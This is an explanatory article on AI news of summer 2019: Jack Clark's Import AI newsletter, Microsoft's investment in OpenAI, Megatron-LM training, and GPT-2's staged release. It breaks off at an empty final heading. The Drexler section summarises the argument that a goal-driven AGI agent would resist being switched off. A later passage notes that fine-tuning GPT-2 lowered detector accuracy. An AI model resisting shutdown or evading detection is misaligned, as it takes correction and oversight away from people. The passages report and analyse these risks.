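# Import AI, July to September 2019: Microsoft's OpenAI deal and the staged release of GPT-2

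## What was Import AI, and what did its issues of summer 2019 report?

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about AI research and policy. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist at *The Register* and *Bloomberg Businessweek*, started it in 2016. He still writes it and keeps past issues on his website. In the fourth issue, he told readers that he was joining OpenAI, the San Francisco AI laboratory, as its strategy and communications director and would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. By the summer of 2019 he was OpenAI's policy director. He later co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, and is now its Head of Public Benefit, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*.

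An April 2018 biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) put the newsletter's readership at more than ten thousand. The OECD's undated profile *Jack Clark*, from Clark's years at OpenAI, gives the same figure, so readership in mid-2019 was probably similar. ITU now puts readership above 100,000 a week. On the newsletter's purpose, Clark writes in *About* that the great challenge of the century is making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people.

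Clark wrote the newsletter while also arguing for particular AI policies on behalf of OpenAI, and the two jobs overlapped in its pages. In *Import AI 161*, he used the word "we" to announce a larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text-writing program. Four issues earlier, he had mentioned his occasional lectures to congressional staff in Washington on AI, measurement and geopolitics, which he called a short version of the newsletter's main concerns. He was also affiliated with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, as he disclosed in *Import AI 171* that autumn.

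### How an issue was built

An issue opened with about six summaries of new research, each under a chatty headline. Clark described what each team had built and how well it worked, and usually closed with a paragraph labelled "Why this matters", giving his own opinion. The label was useful because his opinions often went well beyond the results. In issue 160, he covered a competition to diagnose cassava disease from smartphone photographs. The three best entries distinguished healthy plants from four diseases with about 93% accuracy. Clark went on to predict that everyone would soon have "sensory augmentations" on their phones.

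Seven of the summer's fourteen issues also had "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe", a guest column that Clark lightly edited. "OpenAI Bits and Pieces", a few short items connected with his employer, appeared only in issues 161 and 164. Every issue ended with "Tech Tales", a very short science fiction story by Clark, with a list of its inspirations. In the story for issue 155, computers use so much electricity that the authorities ration computing with tokens, while the very rich build their own power plants. One inspiration he listed was the energy consumption of large AI models.

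Much of the research news concerned language models. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and can therefore write text. It learns by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, called parameters, to improve its predictions, and its size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Developers had settled on training these models in two steps. They first pre-trained a model on a huge, general body of text with one simple objective, then fine-tuned it for a particular task, such as answering questions, with a much smaller set of examples. Clark explained this method in issue 164, when he covered a toolkit from Renmin University and the Chinese company Tencent for mixing and matching the parts of such models. In issue 158 he had called pre-training the new "punchbowl" of deep learning. He expected organisations with plenty of computing power,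 or compute, to compete by building ever larger models.

### The summer's fourteen issues

The issues ran every Monday from Clark's *Import AI 153* (2019), dated 1 July, to number 166 of Clark's *Import AI* (2019), dated 30 September. The first item is about surveillance, which Clark considered "one of the more rapid and undercovered areas of AI progress". Researchers at two Chinese institutions had built DSNet, a program that estimates how many people are in a picture of a crowd, and it beat earlier systems on every dataset they tried. Its design drew partly on residual connections, which pass the output of one part of a network directly to later parts. Microsoft researchers had introduced these for their winning entry in the 2015 ImageNet competition, a contest in labelling photographs.

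Issue 158 described work by researchers at Fudan University and the company Ping An OneConnect, who wanted to label the emotions of people in surveillance footage. They filmed 119 people in half-hour conversations with psychologists, had three psychologists label the videos, and kept only those on which all three agreed. This gave them 200,000 images covering 54 expressions, including "boastfulness" and "neglect". Clark compared the dataset to jet fuel for surveillance. He also warned that much of the science behind reading emotions from faces is contentious. Even when all three psychologists agreed on a label, they could have been wrong about what the person felt.

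Clark worried about drones more than anything else that summer, and wrote in issue 157, "I have a confession to make: I'm afraid of drones." He thought they had far more good uses than bad ones, but he feared them because they are mobile robots, the Islamic State had already used modified ones as weapons, and he expected them to become much more autonomous within a few years. He was writing about SlimYOLOv3, a smaller version of a popular program for detecting objects in images. To make it, a team at the Beijing Institute of Technology trained the original in a way that made its less useful parts easy to identify, removed those parts, fine-tuned the rest and repeated the process. SlimYOLOv3 had about 92% fewer parameters than the original, ran about twice as fast and was roughly as accurate, so it could run on the small chips that drones carry.

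Seven weeks later Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed an attack with ten drones on two Saudi oil facilities. Clark covered it in issue 164, but it was fairly weak evidence for his fear. He noted that the machines looked more like missiles and that people had probably steered them by hand or by GPS. His point was about what more autonomous versions might do. Research in issue 166 bears on that more directly. A team from Harvard, Google and two other universities put a three-kilobyte flight program on a tiny drone, which found its way to a light source in 80% of 105 test flights. Clark called that a long way from good enough for life-or-death use.

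The robotics items were mostly about software for training robots in simulation. Issue 159 covered DoorGym, which generates tens of thousands of different simulated doors for a robot arm to practise on, and issue 153 covered PyRep, a faster link between a robot simulator and the programming language Python. In issue 165, Clark described how researchers at ETH Zurich had trained a simulated four-legged robot by trial and reward. He observed that such work had been at the frontier only four years before and that now everyone was doing it.

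Clark paid nearly as much attention to datasets, sometimes for what they implied about business. Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, released 1,000 driving recordings with 12 million hand-placed 3D boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In issue 161, Clark inferred that Waymo no longer thought such data worth keeping private, and that a company's real advantage lay in how much compute it could apply to the data. He was guessing from one release of part of Waymo's data, but by issue 165 he could point to new driving datasets arriving every month.

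Issues 156 and 157 also covered tests designed to make AI fail. Issue 156 described a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs on which two standard image-recognition programs scored below 3%. Issue 157 covered research in which adding snow, frost, fog and other distortions to pictures reduced the performance of common object detectors by 30 to 50%. Clark called the ability to measure how AI systems fail "a superpower".

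### Omni-use, industry and measurement

Clark returned to a few arguments week after week. The first is that AI is "omni-use", his word for technology that can serve many ends, good and bad, without being redesigned. His example in issue 153 was DSNet, in which a technique for labelling photographs had made crowds easier to watch. In issue 165 he applied the idea to San Diego, which was installing thousands of streetlights with cameras and other sensors. The city could use them to study traffic, but protesters feared that the police could use the same footage to target particular groups.

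He also thought that AI was turning from a craft into an industry, as standard tools replaced one-off work by specialists. Perhaps the best evidence is in issue 163. Two physicians with no coding experience spent about ten hours preparing, then used a Google service that designs neural networks automatically. Four of the five medical image classifiers they made performed about as well as the best published ones. The study attributed the main limitations to the quality of the open medical datasets. Issue 164 reported that McDonald's had bought a start-up that made voice-ordering software for drive-throughs, and Clark expected automation, and arguments about jobs, to follow. By issue 171 he was comparing AI's need for capital with that of industry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

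In the drone item of issue 157, Clark urged policymakers to invest heavily in measuring, forecasting and benchmarking AI, so that public money could go to good uses and officials would have data on the bad ones. He believed that with decent intuitions about drones and AI, society could "get ahead of 95% of the bad stuff". He offered no support for the figure, and knowing that drones are improving is not enough to stop people from misusing them. Someone in government also has to read the measurements. In issue 165 Clark welcomed a bipartisan bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science until Republicans abolished it in the mid-1990s, though he doubted that the bill would pass soon.

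Issue 159 reported that Facebook's RoBERTa had gone to the top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard in August. SuperGLUE is a set of language tasks with a single overall score, which researchers had published only that year as a harder successor to GLUE. RoBERTa scored 84.6, 15 points above the leaderboard's first leader, against a human baseline of 89.8. Facebook had made it by training Google's language model BERT for longer and choosing its settings more carefully. Clark worried that researchers might now beat tests faster than they could write them. He quoted Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, who had written on Twitter that the human baseline was a conservative estimate and bet that the next five or ten points would be quite a bit harder. But Google's T5 reached 88.9 that October, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline in January 2021.

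Something similar had just happened to the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as who "he" is in "Pete envies Martin because he is successful". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on AI safety, recalled in its August 2019 newsletter that a researcher had predicted in January 2017 that no program would get 80 or 90% of them right within two years. The prediction was correct, but six months after the two years ended, the best scores were 89.0 and 90.4%. Those scores may also overstate the programs' ability. The original test had only 273 questions, and as Clark explained in issue 157, they contained accidental statistical patterns that a program could exploit without understanding the sentence. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had therefore written a replacement with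 about 44,000 questions. A government that took Clark's advice would have to keep paying for new tests, and for people able to tell when an old test was no longer a good measure of ability.

### Van der Merwe on Thiel and Drexler

Van der Merwe's column dealt with policy more directly. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, had argued in an opinion piece that AI was primarily a military technology, and had attacked Google for opening an AI laboratory in China. In issue 160 of Clark's newsletter, van der Merwe answered that AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons because its use won't be limited to armies. He thought contact between American and Chinese researchers was valuable because the two countries would need shared standards on safety and on withholding dangerous research, which an arms race would tempt both to neglect. He also repeated the critics'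 point that Palantir had large defence contracts, which is a reason to read Thiel carefully but doesn't refute his argument.

The electricity comparison restates Clark's omni-use idea, and it also supports Thiel a little. If methods for labelling photographs turn into methods for watching crowds, a civilian laboratory can unintentionally help a foreign army or police force. Van der Merwe's stronger argument is that treating a rival as an enemy in advance is harmful, but the facts there were shaky. In issue 164 he compared an American budget request of $1 billion for non-military AI research with Chinese state spending of "tens of billions" a year. He withdrew the Chinese figure in December, in Clark's *Import AI 176*, after CSET estimated the 2018 total at $2.0 to $8.4 billion, roughly in line with American plans.

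In issue 162, van der Merwe described a more theoretical dispute, over what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Safety researchers often pictured it as a single agent pursuing a goal without limit. Such an agent would have reason to resist being switched off, since it could not reach its goal afterwards. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, expected a large collection of narrow services instead. According to van der Merwe's summary, Drexler held that the collection could do anything the agent could, with less of that danger, and that AI was already developing in that direction.

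Critics replied that people would build agents anyway, because some jobs, such as running a business, may need general intelligence, and because one agent might cost less than a suite of services. Van der Merwe added that a collection of AI services might behave like a company, which consists of people doing narrow tasks but can still pursue a goal ruthlessly and in ways its founders never intended. He concluded that researchers should try to predict which kind of AGI was more likely and have a safety plan for either.

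### Missing from the archive

The web archive of these fourteen issues has no item on two of the summer's biggest AI stories. The first is Microsoft's announcement on 22 July that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, Clark's employer. Clark's *Import AI 156* (2019), published the same day, leads with the photographs that defeat image recognition, and Clark's *Import AI 157* (2019), published a week later, leads with the snow and fog. The second is Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook that beat professional poker players that July. MIRI listed both stories in its August newsletter.

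Clark covered the GPT-2 announcement, so he had no general rule against OpenAI news. He was also willing to write about games, and issue 162 opens with a DeepMind toolkit containing more than twenty of them. The same issue has the quarter's only mention of Megatron-LM, a very large language model from the chipmaker Nvidia, in a list of models that are expensive to run. Clark did mention Pluribus in December, when he described a program for the card game Hanabi that Facebook had built on it. He gave no reason there for leaving it out in July, and none in the summer's issues for leaving out Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

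## What did Microsoft's $1 billion buy, and why did language models need so much computing?

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership on 22 July 2019. Microsoft (2019) said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies would jointly build supercomputing technology for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and OpenAI would move its services there. OpenAI (2019) called Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider", meaning OpenAI would rent computing only from Microsoft. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for bringing OpenAI's technology to market, though Fortune (2019) reported that this covered only technology short of AGI. Microsoft did not publish the size of its stake or a timetable for the payments.

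Fortune also pointed out that some of the cash would probably come back to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. So Microsoft was buying a customer as well as a stake in OpenAI, and it wanted customers who would show that Azure could handle advanced AI.

Microsoft had another reason for the deal, which it didn't announce. Six weeks earlier its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had sent an email headed "Thoughts on OpenAI" to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. A redacted copy became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training large models. Microsoft's engineers had needed about six months to reproduce Google's BERT because their computing infrastructure was inadequate. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain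 why he wanted the deal. OpenAI would be a demanding customer, and Microsoft would have to improve its infrastructure to serve it.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of at least $1 billion from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others. By 2019 it expected to need billions for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, according to a statement that TechCrunch quoted. A nonprofit can't offer donors a share of future profits or pay employees in shares, as start-ups do. So in March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could do both. Microsoft's money went to this company.

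Unusually, OpenAI limited what investors could earn. Those in the first round could receive up to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold stakes in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

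Critics thought the profits were "limited" in name only, TechCrunch reported. They had a point, because very few investments return 100 times the money, and the cap makes no difference below that level. Vice's *OpenAI’s Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* added that it was unclear how OpenAI's technology would earn such returns. But Microsoft wasn't in the first round, and later investors negotiated their own caps. By 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

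### Was the deal a good one for OpenAI?

OpenAI justified the deal mostly as a way to pay for computing. It could have built a product instead, but it thought this would distract it from research more than licensing some of its technology to Microsoft would. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chairman, told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, so it could refuse if a licence would harm its mission.

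Dina Bass (2019) of Bloomberg called the deal "an about-face of sorts" in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*. Some people in AI had valued OpenAI as a counterweight to the large technology companies, and now it depended on one of them. The deal also gave OpenAI a commercial reason for secrecy, since customers would not pay to license technology it released for free. OpenAI had already withheld the largest version of GPT-2 that February, citing the risk of misuse. After the July deal, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether OpenAI was withholding a model out of caution or for commercial reasons.

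OpenAI formally had the option Brockman described, but a laboratory that has moved all its work to one supplier isn't in a strong position to refuse it. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The voting rules only protected the board from members with a financial interest, so it was still exposed to pressure from a supplier and investor that could hire the whole company.

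The partnership has loosened since then. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls but whose ordinary shares have no cap on returns. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of it. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

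### Why competing firms might neglect safety

Twelve days before the deal, OpenAI published a paper on the dangers of competition between AI companies. Matthew van der Merwe summarised it in Clark's *Import AI 155* (2019), a week before the announcement. He mentions OpenAI only in a link, although all three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation and thanked Clark for comments on earlier versions.

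Companies usually have good reasons to make their products safe, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that these pressures are weaker in AI. A customer can't tell by inspecting a neural network how likely it is to fail, and often the company that made it can't either. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a biased program rates as likely to reoffend.

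Competition makes this worse if coming first brings a lasting advantage. A company that cuts its safety testing can move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done it, their relative positions are about the same, but their products are more dangerous. Drug companies also gain from speed, and the paper asked why they hadn't cut safety in the same way. Its best explanation was that regulation and liability already make unsafe drugs expensive for the manufacturer.

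They set out the problem as a game between two firms. A firm cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety, and defects if it doesn't. Askell and colleagues used letters for the payoffs, but numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose the payoffs are these, with Firm 1's first in each pair:

| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
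| **Firm 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm 1 estimates that Firm 2 will cooperate with probability p. Firm 1's expected payoff is 3p if it cooperates and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, if it defects. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, and Firm 2 can reason in the same way. Both firms therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

If fines or lawsuits reduce the payoff for defecting alone from 4 to 2, defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, and cooperating is better whenever p is above one half. If a firm that cooperates alone also gets 0.5 instead of 0, p need only be above one third. These changes illustrate three of the paper's five factors: trust in the other firm, a small advantage from exploiting its restraint, and a small loss from being exploited. The other two are a large gain when both cooperate and a large loss when both defect.

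OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) presented four remedies from the paper for a wider audience:

- Companies and researchers should correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks are negligible or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do.
- Companies should work together on safety research and other shared problems, as far as antitrust law allows.
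- They should open more of their work to scrutiny, for instance by explaining their release decisions or paying outsiders to find faults.
- Governments, customers and the industry itself should reward high standards and penalise low ones. One possible reward is early access to the newest computing hardware.

The fourth remedy seems the most important, because trust alone can't solve the first version of the game. Even a firm that is certain its rival will cooperate gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so someone has to change the payoffs. The paper's examples support this. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, and the paper suggests that this may be because a government regulator can penalise nuclear operators.

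The argument depends on an advantage from coming first, which Askell and colleagues conceded may not exist. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes, and some research finds that they often do better. Askell and colleagues described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A single round of the game is also bleaker than real life, where firms meet repeatedly and can punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

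The Microsoft deal probably made cooperation harder, by the reasoning of Askell and colleagues. They wrote that a close race makes the problem worse, and the money helped OpenAI stay close to Google. OpenAI's charter promised that if any safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Askell and colleagues cited this promise as a way to avoid a dangerous race, but Microsoft had just invested $1 billion and had an obvious reason to hope that OpenAI would never have to keep it.

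### How Nvidia split a model across chips

Nvidia's Megatron-LM project, announced in August, is a good example of what such money pays for. In September, *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) explained how the team had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2. Both models are transformers, which process a whole stretch of text at once instead of word by word.

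Each of their chips had 32 gigabytes of memory, and 8.3 billion parameters take up 33 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. The team used 2-byte numbers for much of the work, but training also requires storing the next correction to each parameter, and the standard training method, Adam, keeps running averages of past corrections. A common estimate for this kind of training is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 133 gigabytes for the whole model, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation. By the same estimate, a model with 1.2 billion parameters needs about 19 gigabytes, and the team did train one of that size on a single chip.

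The usual way to train on many chips is to put a full copy of the model on each chip and give each copy different text. This doesn't work when a single copy won't fit on one chip. Shoeybi and colleagues therefore split the model so that each chip held a slice of every layer.

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The first, called attention, relates each word to the words before it. The second multiplies its input X by a grid of parameters called A, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies that by another grid called B. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can suppose it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

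Suppose X = (1, 2), A has the rows (3, 1) and (−2, 1), and B is a column containing 5 and 2. On one chip, XA is (1×3 + 2×(−2), 1×1 + 2×1), or (−1, 3). Replacing the negative number with 0 gives (0, 3), and multiplying by B gives 0×5 + 3×2 = 6.

The obvious way to split the work between two chips is to give each chip one row of A. The first chip multiplies 1 by (3, 1) and gets (3, 1). The second multiplies 2 by (−2, 1) and gets (−4, 2). Each chip now has only part of each sum, so they have to add their results before replacing negative numbers with zero. If they replace the negative numbers first, they get (3, 1) and (0, 2), which add up to (3, 3), and the final answer is 21 instead of 6.

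Nvidia's team split A by columns instead. The first chip takes the column (3, −2), calculates 1×3 + 2×(−2) = −1 and replaces it with 0. The second takes the column (1, 1) and gets 3. Both numbers are complete, so the chips don't need to exchange anything yet. The team then split B by rows. The first chip multiplies its 0 by 5, and the second multiplies its 3 by 2. The chips communicate only once, to add these results and get 6. In general, with A split into columns A₁ and A₂ and B into rows B₁ and B₂, the output is GeLU(XA₁)B₁ + GeLU(XA₂)B₂.

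Attention is easier to divide because it consists of separate parallel units, called heads. Each chip takes some of the heads, and again the chips add their results once at the end. A layer needs two of these exchanges when the model makes a prediction and two more when the computer calculates the corrections. The team only had to add a few operations to existing software.

Eight chips in one server held one copy of the model. The team ran 64 copies on different text and combined their corrections, which took 8 × 64 = 512 chips. Together, the chips performed 15.1 quadrillion calculations a second. A single chip training the small model performed 39 trillion, so 512 chips each running at that speed would have performed about 20 quadrillion. The scaling efficiency was therefore 76% (15.1 ÷ 20). That figure is relative to a single chip running at only 30% of its theoretical peak, so the full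 system ran at about 23% of peak.

The team tested models of three sizes on two standard benchmarks. WikiText103 measures how well a model predicts the text of Wikipedia articles. Its score, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a short passage.

| Model | WikiText103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
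|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 19.3 | 45.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 12.8 | 61.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 10.8 | 66.5% |
| Previous best | 16.4 | 63.2% |

Each larger model did better, though the gains shrank. Each doubling of the parameters added about six points on LAMBADA between the first two sizes, but fewer than three between the second and third.

Training the largest model took 9.2 days, or about 113,000 hours of chip time. At $3 an hour, roughly what cloud companies then charged for such a chip, that comes to around $340,000. The computing for the poker program Pluribus cost $144, according to MIRI's August newsletter. Microsoft's $1 billion would pay for nearly 3,000 runs of the $340,000 kind, but OpenAI was preparing for much bigger ones. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of the graphics chips used for AI. GPT-3, which came out that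 month with 175 billion parameters, was trained on a Microsoft cluster and needed about 26 times as much calculation as Megatron.

### What Clark wrote about scale

Clark expected this competition. He made his "punchbowl" remark about pre-training in an item about ERNIE 2.0, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu pre-trained it on seven tasks, adding new ones over time, and it beat BERT and another model of similar size on the GLUE language tests. Clark noted that Baidu hadn't reported a score on the harder SuperGLUE. He also wondered whether anyone would be able to tell, within a few months, if such models were doing economically useful work.

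Cost was one obstacle to that. After listing expensive models, including Megatron, Clark's *Import AI 162* (2019) describes DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT from the start-up Hugging Face. Hugging Face used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a large "teacher". The student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible word, which gives it more information than the right answer alone. DistilBERT had 66 million parameters and, by Clark's account, up to 95% of BERT's performance. In October, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reported 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters.

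Clark hoped that capabilities would "waterfall" from large models to small ones and reach more people. Distillation makes a model cheaper to use, but someone must first train the large model that the small one learns from. It therefore spreads the benefits of large models without reducing the advantage of the few companies that can afford to train them.

In issue 166 Clark covered research on a public machine, the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (Laanait, Romero and colleagues, 2019) describes training a neural network there to reconstruct the atomic structure of materials from images. The training used up to 27,600 chips of the same type as Nvidia's, with a scaling efficiency of 93%. Clark wrote 26,600 in his text but gave the correct number in his subheading. He concluded that researchers were still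 far from the limit of what they could usefully spread across a supercomputer. He was also impressed that each chip sustained an average of 49.7% of its peak performance, because an OpenAI analysis, based partly on internal experiments, had found about 33% to be more typical.

Summit's 93% was well above Megatron's 76%, but the Oak Ridge team had an easier problem in one respect. Their network had about 100 million parameters, some 80 times fewer than Megatron, so a full copy fitted on every chip. The chips only had to combine their corrections after each step, while Nvidia's also had to exchange results inside every layer. Spreading training across many chips was already close to a solved problem in 2019 for models that fitted on one. Language models had outgrown single chips, so their developers also needed very fast connections between chips, which were part of what OpenAI and Microsoft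 had agreed to build.

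## Did releasing GPT-2 in stages do any good?

The largest GPT-2 was much smaller than Megatron-LM, but OpenAI took nine months to publish it. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more in the same style. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data and code.

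OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong and promised to revisit it in six months. The policy should therefore be judged by whether anyone made good use of the delay.

### Four versions in nine months

In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and named its method "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. It thought this version was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. It was still unsure how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish their own models and whether anyone was misusing GPT-2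 undetected. It also published a large collection of text written by all four versions, so researchers could practise detecting it.

The version with 774 million parameters followed on 20 August. OpenAI planned to release the largest version a few months later, unless its research partners found something alarming or people misused the August release. The partners were Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. When OpenAI published the last version in November, larger models from other developers were already public. OpenAI said it had finished the staged release anyway to give the field a "test case".

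In August OpenAI also published the legal agreement it had written for sharing unreleased models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarised its terms. A partner could use the model for free in approved research, but could not pass it on or use it commercially. It had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, though a laboratory that fears misuse could find such grounds for blocking almost any study of misuse. The agreement also left the partner with unlimited liability and OpenAI with little.

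In issue 161, Clark used two sentences to announce the August model, the agreement and "a report documenting our experiences with staged release", with links. He had helped write the February announcement, the May update and the report. His notice was accurate, but it had no findings and no "Why this matters" paragraph, so readers didn't learn whether the policy was working. In the same issue he questioned another team's decision to publish a face-swapping program without a plan for informing policymakers, but he didn't examine his employer's decision in the same way.

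### How convincing was the text?

The report has more evidence, especially on fake news. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first tested samples that a person had picked from GPT-2's output, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But picking the best samples hides how often a model writes nonsense, so they ran a second study without human selection.

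For this study, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions. Every story continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity on separate scales from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total, which could range from 3 to 12, to a scale from 1 to 10.

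| Version of GPT-2 | Mean credibility | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the last added less than a third as much credibility as the one before. The last gain was also too small to be statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more readers, partly because the largest model's best stories did better. Nineteen people gave the largest model full marks, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter version.

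OpenAI took the small gain as a reason to release the largest model. It is also a reason to doubt that withholding that model after August did much good. If the two versions were almost equally convincing, anyone who wanted to spread fake news could already download one nearly as useful.

The study has limits. All the stories began with the same sentence, and Kreps and McCain tested the versions one after another, so the three groups of readers may have differed. Readers can also find a story credible without being persuaded by it. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported that people mostly couldn't tell GPT-2's text from a journalist's, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. The paper disclosed that Brundage worked for OpenAI. The small effect on readers' views makes the fear of cheap propaganda look somewhat exaggerated,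 at least for a single article read once.

### Extremist text and the limits of detection

The Middlebury team studied whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. They then had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, and used the last sentence of each answer to prompt the next. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that sorted the texts by topic could largely separate the four ideologies.

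This showed that someone with a modest collection of texts could produce propaganda in a chosen style, but not that the propaganda would recruit anyone. The team measured ideology through word choice, and a text can use an ideology's vocabulary while arguing against it. The white supremacist copy, for example, once produced text calling for the destruction of Christianity, probably because one of its sources had listed arguments against Christianity to answer them.

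If websites could reliably detect machine-written text, publishing GPT-2 would matter less. OpenAI fine-tuned Facebook's RoBERTa to distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing, and it was right about 95% of the time. At that accuracy, most flags will be wrong if few posts are machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 1,000. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of post will catch 950 of those 1,000 but also flag 49,950 posts by people, so only about one flag in fifty will be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI thought was probably the minimum for a working system, half the flags would be correct.

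Someone trying to avoid detection could make it harder by fine-tuning GPT-2. In an earlier OpenAI test, detection accuracy fell to 76% after the team fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team tried the detector built into Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and it missed most of their machine-generated extremist text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so they argued that if it flagged even 1 or 2% of an account's posts, experts could reasonably suspect a machine. That argument works only if the detector wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of human posts, and their sample was too small to establish that.

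Grover's developers had argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, which would be a reason to publish it. But OpenAI found that RoBERTa, which isn't designed to write text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of similar size. OpenAI also found that detectors worked better when trained on text from larger models, but this required only the text, which OpenAI had published in May. A laboratory can therefore give defenders much of what they need while withholding the model. This is probably the best technical argument for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

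OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. It attributed the discussion to the press coverage in February, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse didn't seem to understand the technology well enough to do much with it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

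No one knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been very useful to propagandists. The forum monitoring can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiments measured what GPT-2 could do, not whether the delay prevented any misuse.

### How easy was GPT-2 to copy?

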